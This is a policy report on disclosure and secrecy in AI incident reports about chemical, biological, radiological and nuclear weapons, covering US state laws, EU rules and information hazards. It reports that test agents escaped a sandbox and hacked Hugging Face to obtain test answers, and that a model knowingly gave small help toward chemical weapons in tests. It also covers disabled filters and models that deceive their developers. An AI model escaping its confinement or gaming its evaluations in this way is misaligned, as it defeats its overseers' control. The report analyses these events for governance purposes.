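# Public disclosure and national security secrecy in reporting AI incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

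## What an AI weapons incident report is, and why its disclosure is disputed

Companies that train advanced AI models monitor how people use them, and sometimes find that a user has sought help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. An AI weapons incident report is a company's account of such an event to someone outside the company, such as the police, a state agency, a rival company or the public. For several years these reports were voluntary. California has required them for the most serious events since January 2026, the European Union has its own reporting requirement, and New York and Illinois will follow at the start of 2027. These laws leave much of the dispute over who should see the reports unresolved. A report detailed enough to help defenders may also help attackers, but a vague one may not let readers judge whether the company acted well.

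### Basic terms

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, the four kinds of weapon usually counted as weapons of mass destruction. Nerve gas is a chemical weapon, and a deliberately spread disease is a biological one. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, unlike a nuclear weapon such as the bomb the United States dropped on Hiroshima.

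A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) or Anthropic (the maker of Claude), that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

This report defines a CBRN incident broadly, as any event in which a user asked an AI model for help towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model gave such help, whether or not harm followed. This includes cases where someone asks a chatbot how to make a poison, gets a usable answer and does nothing with it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a dangerous request that a company's filter blocks. The statutes use narrower terms, most of which depend on harm that has already happened.

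Dual use describes knowledge or research that serves both good and bad ends. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an account of how people had abused Claude, gives the example of botulinum toxin, which several nations pursued as a weapon and doctors now use in tiny amounts to treat migraine and wrinkles.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. In one case of low uplift, members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, reportedly asked a chatbot about modifying motorcycles for jumping and then used the motorcycles in an attack. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, remarked that a reputable book would probably have served them just as well. With weapons of mass destruction, the size of the uplift depends heavily on who is asking. *Risky Business*, an article from the nonprofit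 Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), distinguishes two dangers that OpenAI had identified. A beginner might learn to make or use dangerous biological materials, and an expert might do so more easily.

### From a flagged conversation to a report

A safety classifier usually raises the first alarm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes it as a smaller AI system that detects when a user asks for a restricted biology task or when the main model produces a harmful answer. When the classifier detects either on Fable 5, a model with strong biological abilities, the system sends the request to a model with weaker ones. OpenAI's monitors block the answer and start an automated review, which people join when needed, according to *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). Automated alarms miss some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield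 and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That analysis covered production incidents in general, so it is only weak evidence of how much weapons monitoring might miss.

Next, somebody has to decide what the flagged conversation means. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained reviewers who read the exchange in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. In biology, that context is often not enough to decide. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering a virus. The request troubled investigators partly because the work would take place at a military research institute. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked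 possible efforts to build biological weapons* that he still could not say whether anyone meant the research for a weapon.

If the reviewers find a violation, the company bans the account. It can do this immediately and without asking anybody, but the effect may not last. The people behind the grant application regained access within days. OpenAI had the same problem in a case unrelated to CBRN weapons, when a user it had banned opened another account and later carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. 512 Pixels' *Sam Altman Apologizes to British Columbia Community* reproduces the letter in which OpenAI's chief executive said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police.

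So the company must also decide whom to tell. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations point to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". That test suits a threatened shooting better than a weapons project. According to OpenAI's research, as reported by NTI, a successful attempt at a biological weapon would probably take weeks or months of repeated questions, and for most of that time no harm would look imminent. However, OpenAI calls its criteria flexible, and for biology it also has a looser standard, under which it "may" notify law enforcement in "egregious cases".

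From the summer of 2025, hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that Pearl summarised in July 2026. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions concerned poisons. Biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the exchanges and, in the *Journal*'s words, judged some "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. That decision was left to its discretion because, as The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* points out, it had no legal duty to notify them.

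When a company reports an incident to a public authority, officials make the final decision on disclosure. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), presents a confidential portal through which developers and members of the public file reports. Cal OES staff review developers' reports and may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency. When they do, they must weigh the risks to public safety and national security. The office must also compile an anonymised annual summary for the Legislature and the Governor, but SB 53 does not require it to publish individual reports.

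### Telling an authority and telling the public

People who argue about "disclosure" often conflate whether an authority learns of an incident with whether the public does. Either can learn of an incident without the other knowing.

California's law strictly requires frontier developers to report incidents but keeps the reports almost entirely confidential. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The statute exempts the reports from the California Public Records Act, which lets citizens ask to see state documents. The state constitution required the California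 Legislature to justify this exemption, and the Legislature said that publishing the reports might endanger people or "compromise the response to an incident".

This arrangement is normal. Companies that find child sexual abuse material report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a national clearing house in the United States. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for January to June 2026, and nobody expects the company to publish their contents. The public can still learn something from a count alone, provided it is a count of the right thing. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), citing a company post, reports that OpenAI also made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so readers cannot tell how many of those referrals, if any, concerned weapons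 of mass destruction. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) notes that the company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

In the ChatGPT poison cases, by contrast, the public learned what had happened from a newspaper, although OpenAI had told no authority. The public record grew out of the press coverage. *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), draws on news articles and includes an AI-written summary. Anyone seeking facts to strengthen a defence would have had little information to use.

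Companies also share information with each other. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks, including CBRN capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that companies will share less if they fear that doing so will lead to penalties or lawsuits. It therefore proposes voluntary reporting for most near misses and compulsory reporting only for events that cross a defined threshold. The concern about candour is reasonable, but the Forum's members would have to file the compulsory reports, so they have an interest in a high threshold. No injury has come to light in the CBRN cases described above, so all of them are near misses, and an authority might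 hear of few similar events under the Forum's scheme. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

### The case for publishing and the case for secrecy

The first argument for publishing is that developers see things governments do not. A company that reads millions of conversations may notice that laboratories of a particular kind have begun asking a certain type of question, and if it stays silent, nobody else may find out. The company also cannot deal with the problem alone. The operators in the grant case had built a service that sent the requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model, so a ban by one company moved some of the risk to another.

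Publication also exposes the company's own conduct. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI internally flagged its GPT-5 model as high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. The Decoder, citing the *Journal*'s investigation, reports that employees kept finding problematic answers after release and that the company lowered the rating that autumn. OpenAI may have had good reasons, but outsiders could not ask for them until the *Journal* reported this the following July. A confidential report to a regulator would have partly addressed this problem, but only for people willing to trust a regulator whose work they cannot see.

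Those who favour secrecy can reply that nobody can take back a published detail, and that recipes are not the only dangerous information. A beginner who asks a chatbot for a poison usually cannot tell a correct answer from a confident mistake. The experts who reviewed ChatGPT's answers could, so a report that matched their verdicts to particular answers would supply the knowledge the beginner lacked. A description of how a safeguard failed could help someone else get past it, at least until the company repairs it, and OpenAI gives this as its reason for withholding some details of its defences. Secrecy can also protect people under suspicion. Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries in its biological cases because the researchers were working scientists whom it did not accuse of intending harm.

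A single sentence in an incident report can be useful to developers, legislators and people seeking a weapon. Suppose a report states that on a certain date a named model gave a correct answer about a named toxin and that the company's filter did not stop it. A rival developer can test its own filter for the same gap that day. A legislator can compare the incident with the company's earlier assurances. Someone who wants the toxin learns which model to ask and that its answer is reliable. Removing the toxin's name makes the sentence much less useful to that person, but also to the rival developer, and only slightly less useful to the legislator. Much of the dispute is about how often a report can leave out details that help an attacker and still be useful to others, and who should decide what to leave out.

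### How reporting became a legal duty

Reporting on AI misuse was largely voluntary at first, but laws requiring it soon followed. In 2024 the European Union adopted its AI Act, which includes a duty to report "serious incidents". The same year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of the state's present law, and asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a system for reporting harms that appear after a model's release. Newsom signed the present law, SB 53, that September, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) called it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. Companies also continued to publish voluntarily. Anthropic issued three threat reports in 2025,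 and its September 2026 report added biological cases, which to its knowledge no private company had published before. In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) also proposed that governments require developers to disclose risks and incidents on an ongoing basis. New York's RAISE Act, which borrows California's definition of a critical safety incident, and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), when Cal OES must also begin producing its yearly summaries.

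## Which events have to be reported

No American state law requires a company to report any of the CBRN incidents described so far. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report only a "critical safety incident", and nearly every event that qualifies involves death, injury or enormous property damage. The one exception is a model deceiving its developers. The European Union requires reports of much smaller harms, but in most cases only after the harm has happened.

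### The definition the three states share

The enacted text of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Stolen weights: someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's filters.
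- Catastrophic harm: harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control: the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

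The definition covers weapons through the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of the listed ways. The one that concerns weapons is giving "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a CBRN weapon. The others are evading human control, and committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315, use the same definitions almost word for word.

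All three laws exclude risks from information that is already public "in a substantially similar form" somewhere other than an AI model. If a chatbot repeats a method from a chemistry textbook and a poisoner uses it, the company has nothing to report under the weapons provision, regardless of how many people die. The exclusion makes sense when the model gave the attacker no extra help. It is harder to apply when the model combined facts scattered across dozens of papers, because combining them may be the help an attacker needed. The statutes do not settle whether the combined answer is "substantially similar" to its sources, and the company is the first to decide.

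Legislators narrowed these definitions deliberately. In July 2025 a California State Assembly committee analysis described a bill with a casualty threshold of more than 100 deaths. By September the threshold had fallen, but another Assembly analysis recorded that amendments had added the exclusion for public information and limited some incident categories to events "that actually result in harm". New York also narrowed its bill. According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, the original version would also have required reports of incidents that merely showed an increased risk of critical harm.

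California's whistleblower statute, in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, defines the same term more broadly. It includes thefts of model weights that cause only property loss, and it covers general-purpose models below the frontier threshold.

### Deadlines and contents in the states

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), sets a 15-day reporting deadline. New York allows only 72 hours under New York State Senate's *Section 1422. Reporting* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot wait for an internal investigation to finish before reporting. Illinois uses the same deadline and reasonable-belief test.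 Its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The reporting duty begins on 1 January 2027, a year before the law's requirements for published safety frameworks and independent audits.

The reports can be very short. California and New York provide for reports that give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Illinois's reporting form must cover the same four points, although the clause that imposes the duty to report lists only the first three. None of the laws expressly requires a developer to explain what the user asked, how the model answered or which safeguard failed. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

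Every frontier developer has a duty to report, but California, New York and Illinois fine only those with more than $500 million in revenue. New York and Illinois match California's maximum fine for a first violation and raise it to $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York originally planned penalties ten times as large.

### The European Union's lower threshold

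The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, are incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" lead to a death or to serious harm to a person's health, property or the environment. The definition also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, but not near misses. One seriously injured person is enough, whereas the American threshold for weapons is more than 50.

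Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in medical devices or hiring. Providers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

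The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025, turns that phrase into deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The Code keeps the periods of two, ten and 15 days and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights. Each period starts when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

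The Code also requires far more detail than the American laws do. Signatories have to describe the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in them, their own response and the root cause. They must also include any related patterns they have noticed, such as data on near misses, so a European report on a serious incident can include near misses as background. The Commission has issued a template for these reports.

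As of December 2026, a frontier developer faces enforceable reporting duties in California and the EU. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. A company that has not signed the Code must still comply with Article 55, but can show its compliance in another way.

### Five test cases

The table shows how each law applies to five kinds of event, assuming a frontier model was involved and the developer knows the facts.

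| Event | California (in force) | New York and Illinois (from January 2027) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter blocks a request for pathogen work | No report | No report | No report |
| A model assists with chemical weapons in a company test | No report | No report | No report |
| A thief copies model weights and nobody is injured | No report | No report | Report within 5 days under the Code |
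| Police stop a plot before anyone is hurt | No report | No report | No report |
| An attacker releases a weapon | Report within 15 days if the model gave expert-level help and the harm crosses the threshold | Report within 72 hours on the same conditions | Report within 10 days of learning that the model was involved in a death, or 15 days for serious injury |

A blocked request is the simplest case because it harms nobody, even if the user was a trained biologist with laboratory access and a real plan.

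Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes a real case similar to the company test. In tests where the model operated a computer, it sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help to efforts to develop chemical weapons. The finding is a warning about how the model might behave with real users, but it may not have to be reported as an incident, because nobody is injured in a test and a model that helps a simulated criminal is not necessarily deceiving its developer. California could still learn of such a result from the summaries that SB 53 requires. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new model, and must send Cal OES summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. But these summaries need not mention any particular test result.

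The state laws require a developer to report stolen weights only after somebody is hurt. A thief could spend months removing the model's safeguards and using it to plan an attack before the developer had any duty to report the theft. The Code's five-day deadline gives European officials a chance to act before anyone is hurt.

The foiled plot exposes a gap in SB 53's 24-hour rule, the most urgent of California's reporting duties. The rule applies only when the imminent danger to life comes from "a critical safety incident", so such an incident must already have happened. If a user tells a chatbot that he has made a nerve agent and will release it tomorrow, he has not yet hurt anyone, so there is no such incident and SB 53 does not require the company to call the police. New York and Illinois copied this wording. The rule would apply if a first release had injured 60 people and the attacker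 had more of the agent, or if a model that had deceived its developer now threatened lives. Most companies would surely call the police about the nerve agent voluntarily, and OpenAI's own policy covers imminent threats.

Even an actual release may fall below the American reporting threshold. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. If a frontier model had helped the sender, the casualties alone would not have required a report in any of the three states, unless a regulator successfully argued that a smaller attack can count as the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk. In the EU, a single death would have been enough to require a report.

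### The Hugging Face breach

The best-known test of the American definition so far involved hacking rather than weapons. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction, could conduct cyberattacks. Some ran on its GPT-5.6 Sol model and others on a more powerful unreleased one. Staff had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers to the test. According to a later court complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the intruders had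 accessed five customer datasets.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the state definition and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report any of this. The breach injured nobody and caused nothing like $1 billion in damage, which left only the deception category. That category has several conditions, and an event must meet them all:

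- The model must deceive its developer. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and sought stolen answers, but they might simply have been using every available means to solve the task. The public facts did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
- The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it. This condition was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company.
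- The event must show materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest condition to meet, since the breach did limited damage and was a long way from mass injury.

The state soon reached the same conclusion. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, told Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake.

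Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that the definition is circular. A company often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or whether an event reveals a greater risk, until someone investigates. Incident reports are supposed to prompt that investigation, but the law requires a report only once the results are known. The problem is arguably worse for weapons, because in a typical CBRN incident a person misuses a model that is following instructions. The deception category then does not apply, and the company has to report only after an attack.

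Officials learned of the Hugging Face breach because the companies chose to disclose it. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had made only 27 of them public. The suit, brought under laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, also alleges that OpenAI withheld details of the incidents from investigators (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A company spokesman said that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations. If the figures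 are right, a company can know of dozens of troubling incidents without the public learning of them.

### How high the threshold should be

Arnold and Llerena would require a report whenever an event is likely to change what the government or the public understands about AI risks. The events they suggest include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Model theft and loss of control would count even if they harmed nobody. Under these rules a company would probably have to report both the chemical weapons test and the stolen weights. It would have to report the foiled plot if the model's help had been unusually capable or had bypassed a safeguard. It would usually not have to report a routine blocked request, because officials learn little from a filter that works as intended.

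Their strongest argument about the present laws is that if a company must report only mass casualties, the government will learn little that it does not already know. This is slightly overstated, because after a chemical attack the police would know about the victims but perhaps not that the attacker had spent months consulting a chatbot. The developer might be the only one able to tell them, though the information would arrive too late to prevent that attack.

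A report of a few sentences costs very little, although cost is the usual objection to a lower threshold. Applying the existing definition may cost more than filing a report, since lawyers must work through each condition before deciding that no report is due. The larger costs come from monitoring and security. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. It said its own new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". An expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that such rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

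Irrelevant reports are a more serious concern. Sidhu and colleagues note that automated monitors already produce so many alerts that sorting real incidents from false alarms takes considerable human effort. If companies had to report every blocked question about a pathogen, a small state office would receive a great many reports about students, novelists and vaccine researchers. A lower threshold could avoid this by requiring a report only after a trained reviewer had confirmed that a user was seeking a weapon. OpenAI banned hundreds of users over questions about poisons and biological weapons, and disclosed some 80 loss-of-control events to investigators. An agency with a few specialists could handle that many cases, particularly if companies reported the less serious ones as periodic totals, an approach Arnold and Llerena also favour.

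Their proposed trigger also has a weakness, because a company would have to guess what would surprise a regulator, and two honest companies could guess differently. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the list through regulations as it learned which events mattered. California may be moving in this direction, since CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September the governor ordered new safety rules that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed.

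A duty to report what companies find could also discourage them from looking. Anthropic discovered the chemical weapons problem because it had built a test for it. If the law required companies to report every such result, a less careful company might run fewer or easier tests. Arnold and Llerena recognise this danger and would set minimum requirements for risk assessments. SB 53 sets no such minimum and largely leaves each company to design its own assessments.

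A further objection to a lower threshold is that it would create a growing collection of reports on how people had sought weapons from AI models and which attempts had worked. This objection has less force for ordinary hacking incidents. The statutes exempt such reports from public records requests, but a thief or a careless employee could still expose them. That danger is small under the present laws because reports are rare and contain little. It would grow if legislators adopted all of Arnold and Llerena's proposals, because they want both more reports and more detailed ones. Their questions about the Hugging Face breach include how hard the sandbox was to escape and how the company detected the intrusion. For a biological incident, the equivalent questions would be how the user got past the filter and how good the answer was.

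Legislators could lower the threshold without requiring a full report in every case. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where a full report would interfere with an emergency response, a company could first file a simple notice and supply the details later or on request. For CBRN incidents, this would also help protect sensitive information. The company could report that a reviewer had confirmed a weapons-related request and whether the model had answered it, which would alert officials but reveal little to anyone who stole the notice. The company would keep the conversation itself, and officials would ask for it only when they had reason to investigate.

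## Which details help an attacker

The short notices that the state laws require reveal almost nothing, but an agency needs more detail to prevent the next incident, and some of that detail would also help an attacker. Biologists and philosophers were arguing about how to separate information that helps prevention from information that helps an attacker long before ChatGPT existed. The best-known attempt to publish a dangerous finding without its dangerous parts was probably made in 2011 and 2012, during a dispute over two bird flu papers.

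### Four kinds of information hazard

An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) lists more than two dozen kinds, of which four matter most for incident reports.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, which US law keeps secret as Restricted Data. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without such details. For example, the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb might be all the guidance a well-prepared physicist needs. Showing that something is possible also helps imitators, because they no longer have to worry about wasting years on a dead end. An incident report would create an idea hazard if it revealed that a chatbot had helped an amateur complete a step that experts considered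 too hard for amateurs.

An attention hazard arises when someone singles out one especially potent possibility from many, even if all of them are already published. An attacker has countless ways to do harm, and a list of what worries defenders shortens the search. Incident reports are prone to this because companies tend to write up the cases that frightened them. Conspicuous secrecy can have the same effect. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

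A signalling hazard concerns what people reveal about themselves by speaking. Able researchers may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, for fear of looking like cranks. Similarly, a developer that publishes five biological cases may look more dangerous than a rival that publishes none, even if the rival never looked for any. If customers and politicians draw that conclusion, the more careful developer has a reason to publish less next time.

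### The parts of a report

These hazards do not affect a whole report equally. The table divides a typical report into seven parts.

| Part of the report | Who could exploit it | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or material | Someone still choosing a weapon | Health agencies checking vaccines and antidotes; suppliers screening orders |
| Technique | Someone who has chosen a weapon and is stuck | A small number of biosecurity or weapons specialists |
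| What the model supplied | Someone deciding which model to ask, or whether to trust its answer | Developers and outside testers measuring uplift |
| How the safeguard failed | Anyone who wants forbidden help, until the company repairs it | Developers with similar safeguards; regulators |
| How the company detected the misuse | Anyone misusing a model or planning to | Investigators at other developers |
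| Who the actor was | Someone recruiting experts or seeking revenge | Police, intelligence agencies and other developers |
| How serious it was | Few people, unless it confirms that an answer works | Legislators, health agencies and the public |

An agent's name is often less sensitive than it looks. Anthropic said it was withholding the specific agents and techniques in its biological cases, yet it named the chikungunya virus in one and a virus family in another. This seems reasonable because chikungunya circulates naturally, and a reader who learns that somebody wanted to alter it is no closer to being able to. A working method for a step where most people fail is much more dangerous. It could save an attacker months, and few people need it to build a defence.

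A company can also describe the help a model gave without reproducing it. In a bird flu case, Anthropic judged that Claude had given mainly clerical help, because the company's safeguards had confined the researcher to its weakest models. In another case, a newer model, Opus 5, took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and it supplied the central hypothesis and experimental design. Legislators can learn a good deal from that comparison, but it gives attackers only the well-known fact that stronger models are more useful.

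The danger of describing a failed safeguard depends mostly on whether it has been fixed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts a failure that Anthropic disclosed itself. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and logging of flagged conversations. Anthropic also said that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. The company later had another model reread every message people had sent during the affected period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing, and staff found no clearly concerning misuse in those 62. Publishing this account while the gap was open would have given attackers a reason to apply for those jobs. Now that the gap is closed, the account mainly helps other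 companies check for the same mistake.

Details of how a developer detected misuse can be as sensitive as scientific details about a weapon. A scientific detail usually helps with one weapon, whereas a detection method may protect against many kinds of misuse, and it works partly because the people it catches do not know how they were detected. Attackers also cannot look it up in a library. Anthropic wrote that shared infrastructure had led it to connect one reseller of access to Claude with a network it had already banned. Other developers can look for similar links, but the reseller now knows what to change.

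Results are safer to publish than methods. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, mostly ordinary civilian science. That figure gives outsiders some idea of how common such work is. Publishing the signals that identified the institutions would help them hide. Similarly, a risk report from Anthropic has headings for its real-time classifiers, offline monitoring and threat intelligence. An attacker would expect a large developer to have these, and would gain much more from knowing what triggers them.

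Naming the actor may harm an innocent person. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A scientist who asks Claude for help with a toxin may likewise not know what an employer wants it for. Police and other developers may still need the name, because a banned user can move to another company's model.

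Reports can also reveal how a company built its model. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies warn the government about dangerous model abilities but leave the model's architecture, training data and training techniques out of the reports. Thieves might want these details to build a competing system. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) would share such details with governments, but not with rival developers or outside experts. Leaving them out of a report on a weapons incident has little downside, because officials can usually respond to misuse without knowing how the company trained the model.

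### A test for publication

Bostrom did not try to weigh these hazards against the benefits of openness. A simple way to do so is to publish a detail if better defence would reduce expected harm by more than attackers' learning would increase it. Suppose the detail concerns a weakness in a filter that several companies use. Over a period of T months:

Harm prevented = H × f × (T − d)

Harm added = H × n × g × d

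H is the expected harm per month if the company keeps the detail secret. It is above zero because attackers may find the weakness themselves. If the company publishes the detail, defenders need d months to act on it, after which they prevent a fraction f of the harm. Until then, publishing it would raise the harm by a fraction g if the detail were entirely new to attackers. The last term, n, is how new the detail is, from 0 if every attacker already knows it to 1 if none does. The company should publish if the harm prevented is greater than the harm added.

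The figures below are invented for illustration and are based on a 12-month period, an expected harm of 100 units a month, f = 0.3 and g = 0.6.

| Situation | n | d (months) | Harm prevented | Harm added | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New detail, fast defenders | 1 | 1 | 330 | 60 | Publish |
| New detail, slow defenders | 1 | 9 | 90 | 540 | Withhold |
| Mostly known detail, slow defenders | 0.1 | 9 | 90 | 54 | Publish |

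With these numbers, a completely new detail is worth publishing only if defenders can act in less than four months. If n is 0.1, the limit rises to ten months.

The calculation assumes that attackers lose their advantage once defenders act. This is roughly true of a faulty filter, but a technique for making a weapon may keep working. Disclosure then adds harm for the whole period, so T replaces d in the second formula. Even if defenders acted within a month and prevented 330 units of harm, disclosing a new technique would add 720, so the company should withhold it.

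H appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so a deadlier weapon does not in itself favour secrecy, but it does make mistakes more harmful. In the example, publishing a new detail when defenders are slow causes a net 450 units of harm, and would cause 45,000 if the expected harm were a hundred times greater. Nobody can measure f or g precisely, which is a good reason to be more careful with the worst weapons even though the formula does not require it.

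A company can also delay publication and warn defenders privately. Defenders who need nine months still prevent 90 units of harm by the end of the year, and attackers learn nothing unless the warning leaks. O'Brien and colleagues recommend this approach, adapted from how security researchers report software flaws. Before the public heard about a dangerous ability, a government coordinator would alert the agencies and companies able to respond. In their worked example, researchers discover that a biological design tool has become much better at designing viruses, and forecasts suggest that many more people could have a similar tool within six to 12 months. Agencies would use the time to confirm the finding in a laboratory and help DNA manufacturers screen orders better. They could not wait indefinitely, because n falls as other people make the same discovery, even if nobody publishes it.

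The test counts only harm from attacks, but a detail showing that a company ignored a warning may be worth publishing even if no defender can use it.

### Information that is already public

If n is zero, publication adds no harm, which is a common argument against withholding anything a person could find in a library. The state laws similarly exclude risks from information that is already public. Batalis (2024) notes in *Anticipating Biological Risk* that much of what chatbots offer is already available in laboratory guides, videos and scientific papers. Papers contain especially detailed practical information because other scientists must be able to repeat the work.

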